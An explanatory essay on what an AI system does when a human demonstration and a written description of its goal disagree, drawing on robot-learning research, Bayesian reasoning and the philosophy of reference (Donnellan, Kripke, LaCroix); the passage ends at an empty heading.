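# When a demonstration and a written description of an AI's objective disagree

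## How a demonstration and a description can come apart

People tell an artificial intelligence (AI) system what they want in two main ways. They give demonstrations, by doing the job themselves or choosing examples of good results, and they give descriptions, in the form of instructions, captions or formulas. Computer scientists use the term "specification" for conveying a goal to a machine. In robotics, demonstrations usually come with descriptions. *MolmoAct2* (2026), a paper on a set of robot-control models, describes the standard practice, in which a person steers the robot through a task and each recording includes a sentence describing what the person did.

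The written description and the demonstration usually agree. When they indicate different objects or goals, the system has to follow one of them, find a compromise, or hold off on acting.

A demonstration and a description can disagree partly because they have different weaknesses. *Show or Tell?* (2020) studied how people teach each other by having some teachers act out a task and others type messages. The teachers who acted behaved much the same whether or not the learner shared their view of the scene, while the typists changed their wording a good deal. Demonstration was robust but unspecific, because the learner had to infer the reason for each action. Words were more exact when they worked, but the typist had to guess what the learner did not know. Many typists named the most valuable objects (pink circles) at once and mentioned only later, or never, that triangles were worthless.

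### Two invented cases

In one invented case, a worker is teaching a robot to tidy a storeroom. The worker lifts an orange crate onto the top shelf three times and then writes, "Put the red crate on the top shelf." There is no red crate in the room. Almost anyone who had watched would understand that the worker means the orange crate and wrote the wrong colour. The robot does the job if it shelves the orange crate instead of waiting for a red one, which would achieve nothing useful.

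If a red crate is added to the floor nearby and nothing else changes, the robot can now follow the instruction literally, but doing so would put a crate the worker never touched on the top shelf. The orange crate is still the better guess, since it would be odd to lift the wrong crate three times with the right one in reach. But that guess is less certain than before, because the worker may have been writing down the next job rather than the last one.

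Suppose a nurse carries three vials to the fridge and writes, "Keep the insulin in the fridge." The vials contain saline, and the insulin is on the counter. A robot that copies the nurse will refrigerate the saline, which doesn't need it, and leave out the insulin, which slowly loses strength in the warmth. A patient may later get an injection that doesn't work properly.

Always trusting the example gives the right result with the crate but a harmful one with the vials, and always trusting the words gives the right result only with the vials, so neither works as a general rule. The worker uses "the red crate" only to pick out a crate already in mind, which philosophers call a referential use. The nurse means whatever is in fact insulin, which they call an attributive use. The two exchanges have the same form, since in each a person handles one thing and names another. Distinguishing them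 requires outside knowledge, such as the fact that insulin needs to be kept cold and saline does not. The robot also has to be able to identify what the vials contain. Otherwise, it will take the nurse's sentence as information about the vials and detect no conflict.

Checking the instruction against the room catches only some of these mistakes. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a test of whether robots decline instructions they should not carry out, has separate categories for a missing referent (nothing in the scene matches the words), an ambiguous referent (several things match) and a false premise (the scene contradicts something the instruction assumes). The storeroom without a red crate is a case of a missing referent. Once somebody puts a red crate on the floor, exactly one object matches the words and the robot can lift it, so the check finds no problem and only the three lifts reveal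 the mistake.

### Four causes of conflict

Robot training data contain many errors like the one in the crate case, where the target is right but the word is wrong. *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (2026) deals with recordings in which the robot behaves correctly but the attached instruction is false, and notes that earlier methods for cleaning such data typically assume the instruction is correct. Some descriptions are uninformative rather than false. *MolmoAct2* gives the example of "Test run", a label (a short description attached to one example) from a crowd-sourced collection. People can also give a wrong description because they misremember. *VLN-NF* (2026), which tests navigating robots on instructions that name absent objects, cites a 2002 study in which people misplaced an item in about one of every seven recall trials. A robot sent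 to find an absent object may settle for a similar one or search indefinitely.

The *MolmoAct2* team repaired its labels with a vision-language model, a system that takes in both images and text. The team gave the model some frames from each recording along with the old instruction, and had it write a new instruction to fit the recording. The number of distinct labels rose from 71,121 to 146,485, so the labels became more varied, though not necessarily more accurate. The procedure always favours the demonstration when it conflicts with the instruction. That is reasonable when the robot arm did what its operator intended. In the vial case, the same procedure could well replace "insulin" with "saline", deleting the one correct part of the record.

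In the vials example, the written description is right but the demonstration is wrong. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, describe a real case of the same problem. Amazon's engineers wanted a tool that would give high ratings to strong job candidates, and they trained it on the résumés of people Amazon had already hired. A written description of that aim would have been sound, but the résumés reflected the company's past preference for men, and the tool learned to mark down phrases such as "women's chess club captain". It is unclear how much Amazon used the tool in practice.

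Both kinds of mistake turn up in collections of pictures where a short phrase describes one object and a box drawn around the object points it out. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Referring Expression Comprehension Evaluation in the Era of Large Multimodal Models*, checked three widely used collections by hand and found errors in 14% of 21,586 entries in one, 24% of 21,373 in another and 5% of 14,498 in the last. Some phrases had typing errors, some did not match the boxed object, and some boxes were in the wrong place. The percentages combine these errors, so they do not show how often the phrase was wrong and how often the box was. The collection with the most errors is the one whose rules excluded words for location, and the one with the fewest has the longest phrases. With only three collections this may be chance, but it would also fit with people describing things worse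 when they have less room.

In other conflicts, the demonstration and the description are both correct but incomplete. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) gives the example of a robot arm that carries a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person. Someone demonstrates a path that bends around the laptop and says "Stay away." The path could mean that the robot should avoid the laptop, keep close to the person, or simply move in curves, and the instruction doesn't specify what to stay away from. Together, they indicate that the robot should stay away from the laptop. But if the robot first misreads the instruction as "stay away from the person", the demonstration will seem to contradict it, because the path runs close to the person.

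Gaps like this are common in ordinary instructions. *Naming Objects for Vision-and-Language Manipulation* (2023) found that 17% of the instructions people wrote for a robot left the target object ambiguous, although the researchers had asked for enough detail to identify it. Demonstrations have gaps too. According to *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), people neglect some aspects of a task because they have too much to attend to or because the movement is physically hard. This neglect can be detected because the neglected aspects vary much more from one demonstration to the next than the aspects people take care over.

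Finally, the demonstration and the description can both be wrong. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources*, imagine an assistant that books a flight for its owner, Alice. She has said that she wants the shortest flight, but in the past she usually took cheaper ones. The available flights (at toy prices) cost $1 for nine hours, $2 for five, $6 for two and $9 for one. Going by her words, the assistant would book the one-hour flight, and going by her habits, the nine-hour one. If she minds an extra dollar as much as an extra hour, she would be happiest with the five-hour flight, so both choices would be wrong. As Krasheninnikov and his co-authors point out about a similar conflict, the disagreement proves that at least one of the two inferences is confidently wrong. The other may be wrong too. If her words and habits had misled the assistant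 in the same direction, it would have had no disagreement to alert it to the error.

### Rewards, policies and odds

Alice's flights are also a convenient way into the mathematics. A feature is a measurable property of a situation, here the price and the number of hours. A reward function is a rule that gives each situation a number, higher for what the person wants more. The simplest kind multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

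reward = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

The weights are negative because Alice dislikes both paying and sitting on a plane. Krasheninnikov and his co-authors use −1 per dollar and −9 per hour to represent her words, and −9 per dollar and −1 per hour to represent her habits. In the last column of the table, both weights are −1, which would mean she minds a dollar and an hour equally.

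| Flight | Reward by her words | Reward by her habits | Reward if she minds both equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1, nine hours | −82 | **−18** | −10 |
| $2, five hours | −47 | −23 | **−7** |
| $6, two hours | −24 | −56 | −8 |
| $9, one hour | **−18** | −82 | −10 |

The best flight in each column is in bold. The features stay the same, so changing only the weights can change which flight is best.

A description can be a reward function that a designer writes down. Rudner and Toner describe a robot that should move a mug without breaking anything. The designer might write a formula that rewards distance from other objects and subtracts points for slowness or for putting the mug in the wrong place. This formula is a proxy reward, a stand-in for what the designer wants, and it can misdescribe the designer's goal just as "red" misdescribes the orange crate.

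A reward function defines what counts as good, and a policy is a rule that gives the action to take in every situation. Policies based on different reward functions can produce the same actions for a while. If the orange crate is the only crate in the room, a robot rewarded for getting the orange crate onto the top shelf and a robot rewarded for getting any crate there will make the same lift. Their actions can differ only once somebody brings in another crate.

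That makes it hard to infer a goal from behaviour, a task known as inverse reinforcement learning. Even the small mug-carrying task allows many goals. Hwang and colleagues describe it with five features, such as the distance from the laptop and the tilt of the mug, and give each feature a positive, negative or zero weight. This gives 243 combinations, and they use the 242 in which at least one weight isn't zero.

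The last tool is Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds. If one possibility is three times as probable as its rival, the odds are 3 to 1. In the form that MIT OpenCourseWare's *Prediction and Odds* (2022) teaches, the rule is:

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The Bayes factor is the probability of the evidence if the first possibility is true, divided by its probability if the second is true.

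This example uses the storeroom with the red crate nearby and invented percentages. It assumes that before the lesson the worker was equally likely to want either crate on the shelf, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. A worker who wants the orange crate shelved would demonstrate with it 90% of the time, and one who wants the red crate would pick up the orange one by mistake 1% of the time. The Bayes factor for the demonstration is 90 ÷ 1 = 90 in favour of orange. A worker who wants the orange crate would write "red" 5% of the time, and one who wants the red crate would write it 90% of the time, so the factor for the words is 5 ÷ 90, or 1/18. Multiplying the prior odds by both factors gives 1 × 90 × 1/18 = 5, so the odds are 5 to 1 that the worker wants the orange crate, a probability of about 83%.

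Multiplying factors is valid only when the pieces of evidence are independent given the goal. The three lifts count as one piece of evidence here because a worker who had mistaken the crate once would probably keep mistaking it.

An observation model is an assumption about how likely a person with a given goal is to produce a given demonstration or description. The robot's conclusion depends heavily on this assumption. If workers pick up the wrong crate as often as they write the wrong colour, 5% of the time, the first factor drops from 90 to 18 and the odds become even. The prior matters as much. If the factors for the vials are also 90 and 1/18, but nurses want insulin chilled a hundred times as often as saline, the odds that this nurse wants the saline chilled are 5 to 100, or 1 to 20. The robot should then follow the written description, even though slips are exactly as likely as before.

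### Four views of what the system should do

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes AI that does what a person instructs, AI that does what the person intends, and AI that does what the person's behaviour reveals they prefer. Each suggests what an AI should do when a description and a demonstration conflict. A fourth option is to delay the decision.

- The description decides, so the system does what the instruction or the written reward function specifies, whatever the demonstration showed.
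- The demonstrated target decides, so the system pursues the object or outcome that the demonstrations in fact pick out, even if the description is false of it.
- The demonstration and the description are both evidence of a hidden intention, and the system acts on the intention that best explains the two together.
- The disagreement is itself a reason for doubt, so the system stays uncertain, avoids steps it cannot take back, and asks.

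## What a speaker refers to when the description is wrong

When the robot shelves the orange crate in a room with no red one, it could be obeying the worker or correcting the worker, depending on what the worker's phrase "the red crate" refers to. Philosophers of language have argued over cases like this for sixty years.

The argument began with two older theories of definite descriptions, phrases of the form "the so-and-so". Bertrand Russell held that "The red crate is heavy" claims that there is exactly one red crate and that it is heavy, so the sentence is false if there is no red crate. P. F. Strawson held that if there is no red crate, someone who says the sentence refers to nothing, and so says nothing true or false.

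### Donnellan's two uses

Donnellan (1966), in *Reference and Definite Descriptions*, objected that people use the same description in two different ways. His best-known example is "Smith's murderer is insane." Suppose someone finds Smith's body, sees how brutal the killing was and says this without knowing who did it. The speaker is talking about whoever killed Smith, so the use is attributive. Now suppose Jones is on trial for the murder and behaves strangely in the dock. An onlooker who says the same sentence is talking about Jones. This use is referential, because "Smith's murderer" only directs attention to Jones, and a name or another phrase would have worked as well.

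If Smith in fact killed himself, the person who found the body has called nobody insane, but the onlooker has still called Jones insane, and Jones could fairly complain. Donnellan thinks it would be no defence to reply that Jones isn't a murderer.

Questions work the same way. A guest at a party sees a man holding a martini glass and asks, "Who is the man drinking a martini?" The glass holds only water, but the guest has asked about a particular man, and someone can still supply his name. The chairman of the Teetotalers Union asks the same question after hearing that a man is drinking a martini at the union's annual party. If nobody there is drinking one, the chairman wasn't asking about anyone, and his question has no straightforward answer.

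Donnellan's remarks on orders come closest to the two invented cases. Someone says, "Bring me the book on the table," but the only book is beside the table. If the speaker had a certain book in mind, the helper can bring the one beside the table and ask whether it is the book the speaker meant, and it may be. But suppose the speaker has just heard that someone put a book on a prized antique table, where nothing should be. If the table turns out to be bare, nobody can obey the order, because no other book will do. The worker's order about the red crate resembles the request for a book the speaker had in mind. The nurse's order resembles the one about the antique table, since if the building had no insulin, the robot could not carry out the order by chilling something else.

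Donnellan argues that a speaker can have a particular person in mind and still use a description attributively. He imagines that everyone believes Jones murdered Smith, and that a speaker calls Smith's murderer insane because only an insane person would kill so horribly. The use is attributive, so if the murderer is another man who is insane, the speaker is right, even though he would have named Jones. A speaker can also use a description referentially without believing that it fits. In Donnellan's example, a visitor who thinks the man on the throne is a usurper refers to him by asking the man's followers, "Is the king in his countinghouse?"

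In the vial example, the nurse has three particular vials of saline in mind and mistakes them for the insulin. The nurse still uses the description attributively, because the order is meant to keep insulin cold. A robot that went only by which vials the nurse had in mind would chill the saline.

A referential use can fail, but only in extreme cases. Donnellan imagines someone who sees a figure in the distance and asks whether the man carrying a walking stick is the professor of history. If the man is carrying an umbrella, the speaker has still asked about him. If the figure is a rock, the speaker has referred to the rock, though the question no longer makes much sense. The speaker fails to refer to anything only if nothing is there and the figure was a trick of the light. Getting the colour of a crate wrong is much more like mistaking an umbrella for a walking stick than like seeing a figure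 where there is nothing.

### What the speaker means and what the words mean

Suppose the worker had said "The red crate is on the top shelf" instead of giving an order, and the orange crate was up there. Donnellan would say that the worker may well have said something true of the orange crate. Saul Kripke disagreed. His *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference* (1977) distinguishes what a speaker refers to on one occasion from what the words refer to in the speaker's language. In his main example, two people see Smith in the distance and take him for Jones. One asks, "What is Jones doing?" and the other answers, "Raking the leaves." In a sense they have been talking about Smith, but the name "Jones" still refers to Jones.

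The lecture notes *Kripke on Donnellan* illustrate the same gap for whole sentences. A sentence may mean only that the police are around the corner, while the speaker means that it is time to leave. This doesn't give the sentence a second meaning, and Kripke thinks the man with the water glass is no reason to give the description one either. He argues that even in a language whose speakers had agreed to follow Russell's theory, people would sometimes mistake water for a martini, call the man "the man drinking a martini", and understand each other. Since Donnellan's examples would also occur in that language, they can't prove that English works differently.

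On Kripke's account, the worker still means the orange crate, even though the worker's words are false of it. A robot carrying out the order can largely ignore the dispute over truth, because Donnellan and Kripke agree on which crate the worker means. The dispute matters more for what the robot learns about the word "red". If it concludes that "red" is the right word for that crate, it will misunderstand the next person who asks for something red. The robot should therefore act on what the worker meant but keep the ordinary meaning of "red" in its vocabulary.

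A report can record both what a speaker refers to and how the speaker describes it. *Donnellan*, a set of teaching notes (Cohen, 2008), considers how to report the remark about Jones without endorsing it. "He said that Smith's murderer is insane" suggests that the reporter also thinks Jones did it. Cohen's solution is to report that the speaker said that the person he takes to be Smith's murderer is insane. In the storeroom, the equivalent is "The worker wants the crate that the worker called red on the top shelf", which is true and still identifies the crate. People seldom talk like this because it sounds like an accusation. In Cohen's example, a man points out his wife and says that she is beautiful, and someone reports that he praised "the woman he believes to be his wife".

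A. F. MacKay objected in 1968 that if speakers can refer to things their words don't fit, then anything can refer to anything. He compared Donnellan to Humpty Dumpty, who uses words to mean whatever he chooses. Donnellan replied that a person can't seriously intend a listener to think of a book on hearing "the rock" without some reason to expect that the listener will do so. The worker does have such a reason, having just lifted the orange crate three times.

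The reply makes reference depend partly on what an audience could work out. Smit (2018) calls this "public reference" in *Speaker's reference, semantic reference and public reference*. A speaker publicly refers to whatever the cues available at the time indicate that they mean, which is usually what they have in mind. If the worker wanted the red crate but picked up the orange one by mistake three times, the cues would indicate the orange crate. The robot has only the cues, so it could reason perfectly and still shelve the wrong crate.

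### How names stay attached to things

The problem is sharper for names, since a name such as "Einstein" has no obvious content that could be true or false of anyone. Gottlob Frege and Russell's description theory supplies that content with a description the speaker associates with the name, and the name refers to whatever uniquely fits the description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) gives the example of "Bush". One speaker might associate the name with "the previous U.S. president", while Laura Bush might associate it with "my husband".

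Kripke attacked this theory in *Naming and Necessity*, lectures he gave in 1970. If the theory were right, people who know only that Einstein was a physicist could not refer to him, since that description fits thousands of others. People who believe that Einstein invented the atomic bomb would be talking about Robert Oppenheimer, in the encyclopedia's version of the example. Kripke's most famous case concerns Kurt Gödel, who proved that arithmetic is incomplete (roughly, that no consistent system of axioms of the usual kind can prove all its truths). Many people know nothing else about him. Kripke imagines that a man called Schmidt did the work and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript and took the credit. The description theory implies that everyone who knew Gödel only for the proof would then have been talking about Schmidt. Kripke thinks they would plainly have been talking about Gödel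 and would have had a false belief about him.

He also noticed that a name keeps referring to the same thing in situations where a description would refer to something else. If Aristotle had died in infancy, "the last great philosopher of antiquity" might have referred to Plato, but "Aristotle", as people now use the name, would still refer to the child who died. Instructions can differ in the same way. "Inspect the heaviest crate" can send a robot to a new crate after every delivery, while "Inspect crate 14" always sends it to the same one.

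Kripke sketched a causal theory to replace the description theory. Someone first names a thing, often by pointing at it. Other people pick up the name and pass it on, each intending to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. This chain leads back to the thing even if everything people believe about it is false. The intention is necessary. In Kripke's example, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark has started a new chain.

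A demonstration can fix a referent, as a first naming does. Once the three lifts have established which crate the lesson is about, a wrong colour word doesn't change that. But Kripke allowed that a description fixes the reference of some names. The London police used "Jack the Ripper" for whoever had committed most of a series of murders, and Urbain Le Verrier may have named Neptune before anyone had seen it, as the planet disturbing the orbit of Uranus. "Insulin" in the nurse's note is more like "Jack the Ripper" than like "Gödel", because no earlier handling of a vial can make saline count as insulin.

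Defenders of the description theory can also explain the orange crate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports John Searle's reply to Kripke that a name refers to whatever fits most of what the speaker associates with it, including things the speaker couldn't put into words. Something similar might hold for the worker, who thinks of the crate as the one just lifted, about this size, and red. The orange crate fits all of that except the color. The vials are harder for the theory to explain. The nurse thinks of them as the ones just carried, in these containers, and full of insulin, so the saline vials fit most of the nurse's beliefs but not the one that matters. Counting matches therefore isn't enough without a way to tell which ones the person cares about.

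### What pointing leaves open

The causal theory starts from a first act of naming, which also needs explaining. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines someone pointing at two nuts and saying, "That is called 'two'." A learner could easily take "two" to be the name of those nuts.

The worker has the same difficulty. Suppose the worker points at the orange crate and says, using a made-up word, "This is a dax." The worker might be naming the thing as a crate, as something orange, or as that individual object. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as". Light from the crate reaches the worker's eyes in the same way in each case, so the causal connection alone can't settle what the word means. The difference begins to matter when someone brings in a green crate and an orange toolbox. "Dax" covers the green crate if it means crate, the toolbox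 if it means orange thing, and neither if it is a proper name.

Pointing at the same crate again doesn't help, but pointing at the green crate and using the same word would. Inferring a reward from behaviour has a formal version of this problem.

The natural answer is that the worker's intention decides. Kipper and Soysal, in *A Kripkean Argument for Descriptivism*, argue that anyone who accepts this has already returned to the description theory. They rely on two principles that they find in Kripke's own remarks. The first is that if a speaker intends a word to refer to exactly the things with a certain property, that intention is sufficient for the word to refer to them when the speaker uses it. Kripke agrees that someone who resolves to use "Gödel" for whoever proved the theorem would refer to Schmidt if Schmidt proved it. The second is that an intention is also necessary for a causal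 chain to fix what a word refers to. The speaker must intend to refer to whatever the chain leads back to, and the aardvark's owner has no such intention.

If a speaker's word refers to something because of a causal chain, then by the necessity principle the speaker intends to refer to the thing at the far end of that chain. Being at the far end of the chain is a property, so by the sufficiency principle the word refers to whatever has that property, because the speaker intends it to. This is a description theory whose description specifies the causal chain. Kroon proposed a version in 1987, and *The Fruits of the Causal Theory of Reference* (2023) calls philosophers who take this route causal descriptivists.

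Michael Devitt holds that people must intend to follow others' usage when they learn a word, but needn't go on intending it. Kipper and Soysal reply with a patient who learns "arthritis" from doctors and later decides to use it for inflamed muscles as well. They say the patient can surely do that, and they think Devitt's view would rule it out. It might not, since Devitt could let a new decision override the old link. Kipper and Soysal consider a weaker principle of that sort, on which causes outside the speaker fix reference unless the speaker exclusively intends something else. They call this the more promising way to resist their argument.

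The weaker principle also seems to match how people point at things better. The worker may never have thought about orange toolboxes. If so, there may be no intention about them for the robot to discover, however good it is at reading minds, until somebody raises the question and the worker decides.

### Whether people agree about Gödel

Kripke's case against the description theory relies on readers sharing his reaction to the Gödel story. Machery, Mallon and colleagues (2004), in *Semantics, Cross-Cultural Style*, tested whether they do. They gave short stories in English to about seventy students, some at Rutgers University in New Jersey and others at the University of Hong Kong. One story was Kripke's. Another had the same plot but was about Tsu Ch'ung Chih, whom the story's character knows only as the astronomer who first worked out the exact times of the solstices. After each story,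 the students chose whether the character who uses the name is talking about the person who made the discovery or the person who stole the credit.

Students scored one point each time they chose the thief, as Kripke would, for a total of 0 to 2 across the two stories. The Western students averaged 1.13 and the Chinese students 0.63, so they sided with Kripke about 57% and 32% of the time, respectively. The difference was statistically significant, but the disagreement within each group is at least as striking. The researchers also used two stories modelled on another of Kripke's examples, the prophet Jonah, in which a real person lies behind a legend but nothing in the legend is true of him. On these stories, the groups didn't differ significantly.

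Critics have mostly objected to the question. Deutsch (2009), in *Experimental Philosophy and the Theory of Reference*, pointed out that "talking about" is ambiguous in the way Kripke himself described. It could mean either what the character means or what the name means, so two students could choose different answers without disagreeing. Martí (2009), in *Against Semantic Multi-Culturalism*, objected that the question asks students for a theory of how names work, when the relevant evidence is how they use names. Machery, Olivola and De Blanc (2009) responded by also asking people whether a sentence containing the name was true, and the two kinds of question got similar answers. Sytsma and Livengood (2011) found that answers shifted when the question made clear whether to take the narrator's or the character's point of view.

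The cross-cultural difference has persisted with better questions. Li, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *What Is in a Name?*, asked children and adults in the United States and China to judge whether statements were true, and found the difference already present at age seven. They suggest that it may come from different habits of taking another person's perspective. A robot cannot use these findings to determine what a particular worker means, but they count against building in a single rule for names on the grounds that every competent speaker already follows it.

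### Wanting a thing and wanting whatever fits

What a robot needs to know in the end is what the person wants, and wants divide in much the same way as uses of descriptions. Philosophers call a want *de re* (about the thing) if it concerns a particular object, and *de dicto* (about what is said) if it concerns whatever meets a description:

- *De re*: there is a particular crate, and the worker wants that crate on the top shelf.
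- *De dicto*: the nurse wants it to be the case that whatever is insulin is in the fridge.

*Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018) uses the distinction to define alignment. An AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what the person wants, where "what the person wants" is read *de dicto*. An assistant that buys apples because it thinks its owner likes them is aligned even if the owner prefers oranges. By this standard, the robot that refrigerates the saline may also be aligned, if it sincerely believes that is what the nurse wants. Christiano accepts this because he wants to separate an assistant's motives from its knowledge. An aligned robot can therefore still choose the wrong vials, and it still has to resolve the conflict between the words and the example.

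The distinction also matters if people try to copy their values into a machine. *On my AI Fable*, a post by an entrant in a contest for stories about AI, discusses values that refer to whoever holds them. People care about humans, which could mean caring about these particular creatures, about anything with some quality that humans happen to have, or about "our own kind". A machine that copied the last of these word for word would care about machines. One reader replied, with good reason, that this isn't a real problem for inverse reinforcement learning. A robot that watches Alice make herself lunch can record the goal as "Alice gets lunch" without coming to want lunch itself. The danger is greater for a method that copies the value as Alice would express it.

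June Ku, whose formal theory derives an AI's ethical goals from human brains, takes the descriptivist side. Ku relies on what philosophers call an intension, roughly a function that takes a possible state of the world and returns what a term would refer to there. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may pick out the same animals, but they have different intensions, because there could have been an animal with one organ and not the other. An AI that knew the intension of the nurse's "insulin" would know what to chill even if someone swapped all the vials overnight. A record of which vials the nurse had handled wouldn't be enough to work that out. The drawback is that Ku's theory assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the brains in it. Ku expects a real system to use approximations, and offers the theory as an account of what they should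 approximate.

These distinctions suggest that a robot could try to work out whether the person would still want the object after learning that the description is false of it. The robot wouldn't first have to decide between Donnellan and Kripke. The worker would still want the crate on the shelf after learning that it is orange, but the nurse, after learning that the vials contain saline, would want the insulin in the fridge instead. This test also gives the right result for the speaker who thinks Jones is guilty but is really talking about whoever killed Smith, since that speaker would stop applying the remark to Jones after learning that he was innocent.

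The answer depends on the person's reasons, so the robot can't determine it from the sentence or the object. If the worker's employer kept all flammable goods in red crates on the top shelf, the worker might well take the orange one down again. A "no" rules out the saline, but the robot still has to find something that does fit the description and check that the nurse would want it chilled.

Sometimes nothing fits the speaker's description. Ku considers people who think suffering is bad and a philosopher who tells them that conscious suffering doesn't exist. If their concept of suffering is taken strictly, their concern has no object, and nothing would matter to them. Ku thinks it more charitable to say that suffering exists but has turned out to be a physical process, different from what people had imagined. This reading works when something real plays most of the role people had in mind,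 but some mistaken concepts have no such replacement.

A Victorian official who believes that cholera comes from miasma, a poisonous vapour given off by filth, might order new sewers to clear the miasma from the city and tar fires in the streets to drive it off. There is no miasma, so on a strictly attributive reading nobody can carry out either order. But an official who learned that cholera spreads through contaminated water would still want the sewers, which keep sewage out of the drinking water, and would no longer want the fires.

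## The view that the written description decides

Most instructions describe things that exist, so a system can follow them as written. An instruction to clear miasma from a city is an exception, because there is no such thing as miasma. If there is a red crate in the storeroom, following the written description would mean shelving the wrong crate, but there are still several good reasons to follow it.

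### The case for obeying the words

People can check a written instruction before the robot acts on it. The worker's supervisor can read "Put the red crate on the top shelf" on a screen and correct the colour while both crates are still on the floor. The three lifts are harder to check, because nobody can tell what the robot has learned from them until it moves something. AI developers give similar reasons for writing rules down. OpenAI (2025) publishes its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, partly to invite public discussion of how to improve it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, thinks specific rules can make a model's actions more predictable and easier to test, and relies on them for a few things that Claude must never do.

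Words can also express things that no finite set of examples can. "Put every crate on the top shelf except the ones marked fragile" covers crates that haven't arrived yet. A worker who shelves forty crates and leaves two on the floor may be following that rule or may have run out of room. Prohibitions are even harder to demonstrate. Someone who wants to show a robot that it must never unplug the freezer can only leave the freezer plugged in, which people also do in every other demonstration.

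An instruction also has the authority of the person who gives it. The worker who writes to the robot means to tell it something, whereas a person carrying a crate may only be moving it out of the way. Suppose the worker asks for the red crate to be shelved next and does want that one. A robot that treats "red" as a slip will shelve the orange crate, and it may treat a second request the same way. If the robot always follows the words, the worker can correct a mistake with one more sentence.

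In attributive uses, such as the nurse's note, the words state the purpose. Obeying the words also looks safer across the two cases when the nurse's mistake is in the demonstration, since a wrongly shelved crate is easy to take down and warm insulin may harm a patient. If the nurse had instead chilled the insulin correctly but written "saline", a robot that followed the note might leave the next delivery of insulin on the counter.

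### LaCroix's argument that alignment needs language

LaCroix (2024) goes further in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, arguing that linguistic communication is necessary for robust value alignment. Value alignment means getting an AI system's objectives to match people's.

The argument borrows an idea from economics. A principal–agent problem can arise whenever one party, the principal, delegates a task to another, the agent. A homeowner may want the best price for a house, for example, while the estate agent wants a quick sale. LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, an earlier draft, gives the reasoning in seven steps, which come to this:

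1. Principal–agent problems arise mainly because one party knows something the other doesn't.
2. Value alignment problems have the same structure as principal–agent problems.
3. So value alignment problems also arise mainly from gaps in what each party knows.
4. Solving such a problem requires a way to transfer information, and the more complex the gap, the more powerful the method has to be.
5. So complex value alignment problems require a powerful way to transfer information.
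6. Language is a uniquely powerful way to transfer information.
7. So language is necessary for complex value alignment.

Steps 3, 5 and 7 are conclusions, so the argument rests on the other four. To support step 1, LaCroix cites the economists Laffont and Martimort. They point out that a principal who knows everything the agent knows can write a contract that makes the agent behave as the principal wishes, even if their interests conflict. Conflicting interests are therefore not enough to cause the problem, and LaCroix argues they aren't necessary either. Suppose one player picks a number, another has to guess it, and both win a prize if the guess is right. Their interests coincide, but the second player will probably still guess wrong. The robot in the storeroom is in much the same position.

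The comparison between AI systems and human agents is less exact. A contract works by offering the agent something it wants or threatening it with something it doesn't, and this may not work on an AI. An AI that knew exactly what its owner wanted and didn't care would still be a problem. This difference matters little in the two invented cases, because the robot is trying to help and only lacks information.

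The premise that complex gaps in knowledge require powerful communication is plausible, though, as LaCroix accepts, people who share a lot of background can manage with simple signals. Likewise, a robot that already knows insulin spoils when warm needs less explanation from the nurse.

The premise most open to doubt is that language is so uniquely powerful that it is necessary. LaCroix's reason is that language is compositional, which means that a sentence's meaning depends on what its parts mean and how they combine. People can therefore combine familiar words to describe a goal as exactly as they like. This explains how "every crate except the ones marked fragile" can work, but it doesn't show that language is necessary, because the best method available may not be the only one that is good enough.

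Demonstrations also transfer information, and LaCroix considers inverse reinforcement learning as a possible exception to his claim. He objects that many different reward functions could explain any behaviour, which he says is effectively Wittgenstein's puzzle about rules, in which a finite set of examples fits more than one rule. But the puzzle also applies to words, because a learner has heard only a finite number of uses of "red". LaCroix also objects that behaviour is only a proxy for what people value, and that inverse reinforcement learning relies on the false assumption that people behave optimally. But a sentence is a proxy too, and the assumption isn't essential, since the earlier storeroom calculation allowed for workers' mistakes.

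LaCroix's best reply is that asking people what they want is much quicker than working it out by watching them. This matters when mistakes are serious or people's values change. It supports the weaker claim he falls back on, that language is highly valuable for aligning values. But even his stronger claim wouldn't establish that words should take priority over an example when the two conflict. LaCroix himself stresses that language isn't sufficient for alignment, and a robot might need both the words and the example.

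LaCroix's second argument counts against part of the view that descriptions decide. Early AI programs failed partly because programmers had to write out a rule for every situation. LaCroix thinks written reward functions are rigid in the same way, and that people need language to specify an AI's goals flexibly. This argument implies that a system shouldn't treat a written reward function as final.

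### Instruction ambiguity

A system can follow a written description only if the words determine what to do, and often they don't. Sometimes an object is missing, as in "Stay away", the instruction to the robot arm with the coffee mug. Sometimes a word has two senses, as in "Bring me the light crate", where "light" could mean pale or not heavy. In other sentences, every word is clear, but it's unclear how much of the sentence a word applies to, which is called its scope. "Put the orange crates and boxes on the top shelf" may or may not cover a brown box. "Don't stack all the crates by the door" could forbid stacking any crates there, or only stacking all of them there.

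"The light crate" can literally mean the pale crate or the one that weighs little, so reading the phrase more literally doesn't settle which is meant. But if the worker has just lifted a pale crate with obvious effort, "light" probably means pale. A defender of the written description can accept this and use the demonstration to choose among the readings that the words allow. On that version of the view, the worker's lifts could settle what "light" means but could never make "red" mean "orange". The more people usually leave open in their descriptions, the more this version concedes.

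### What people leave unsaid

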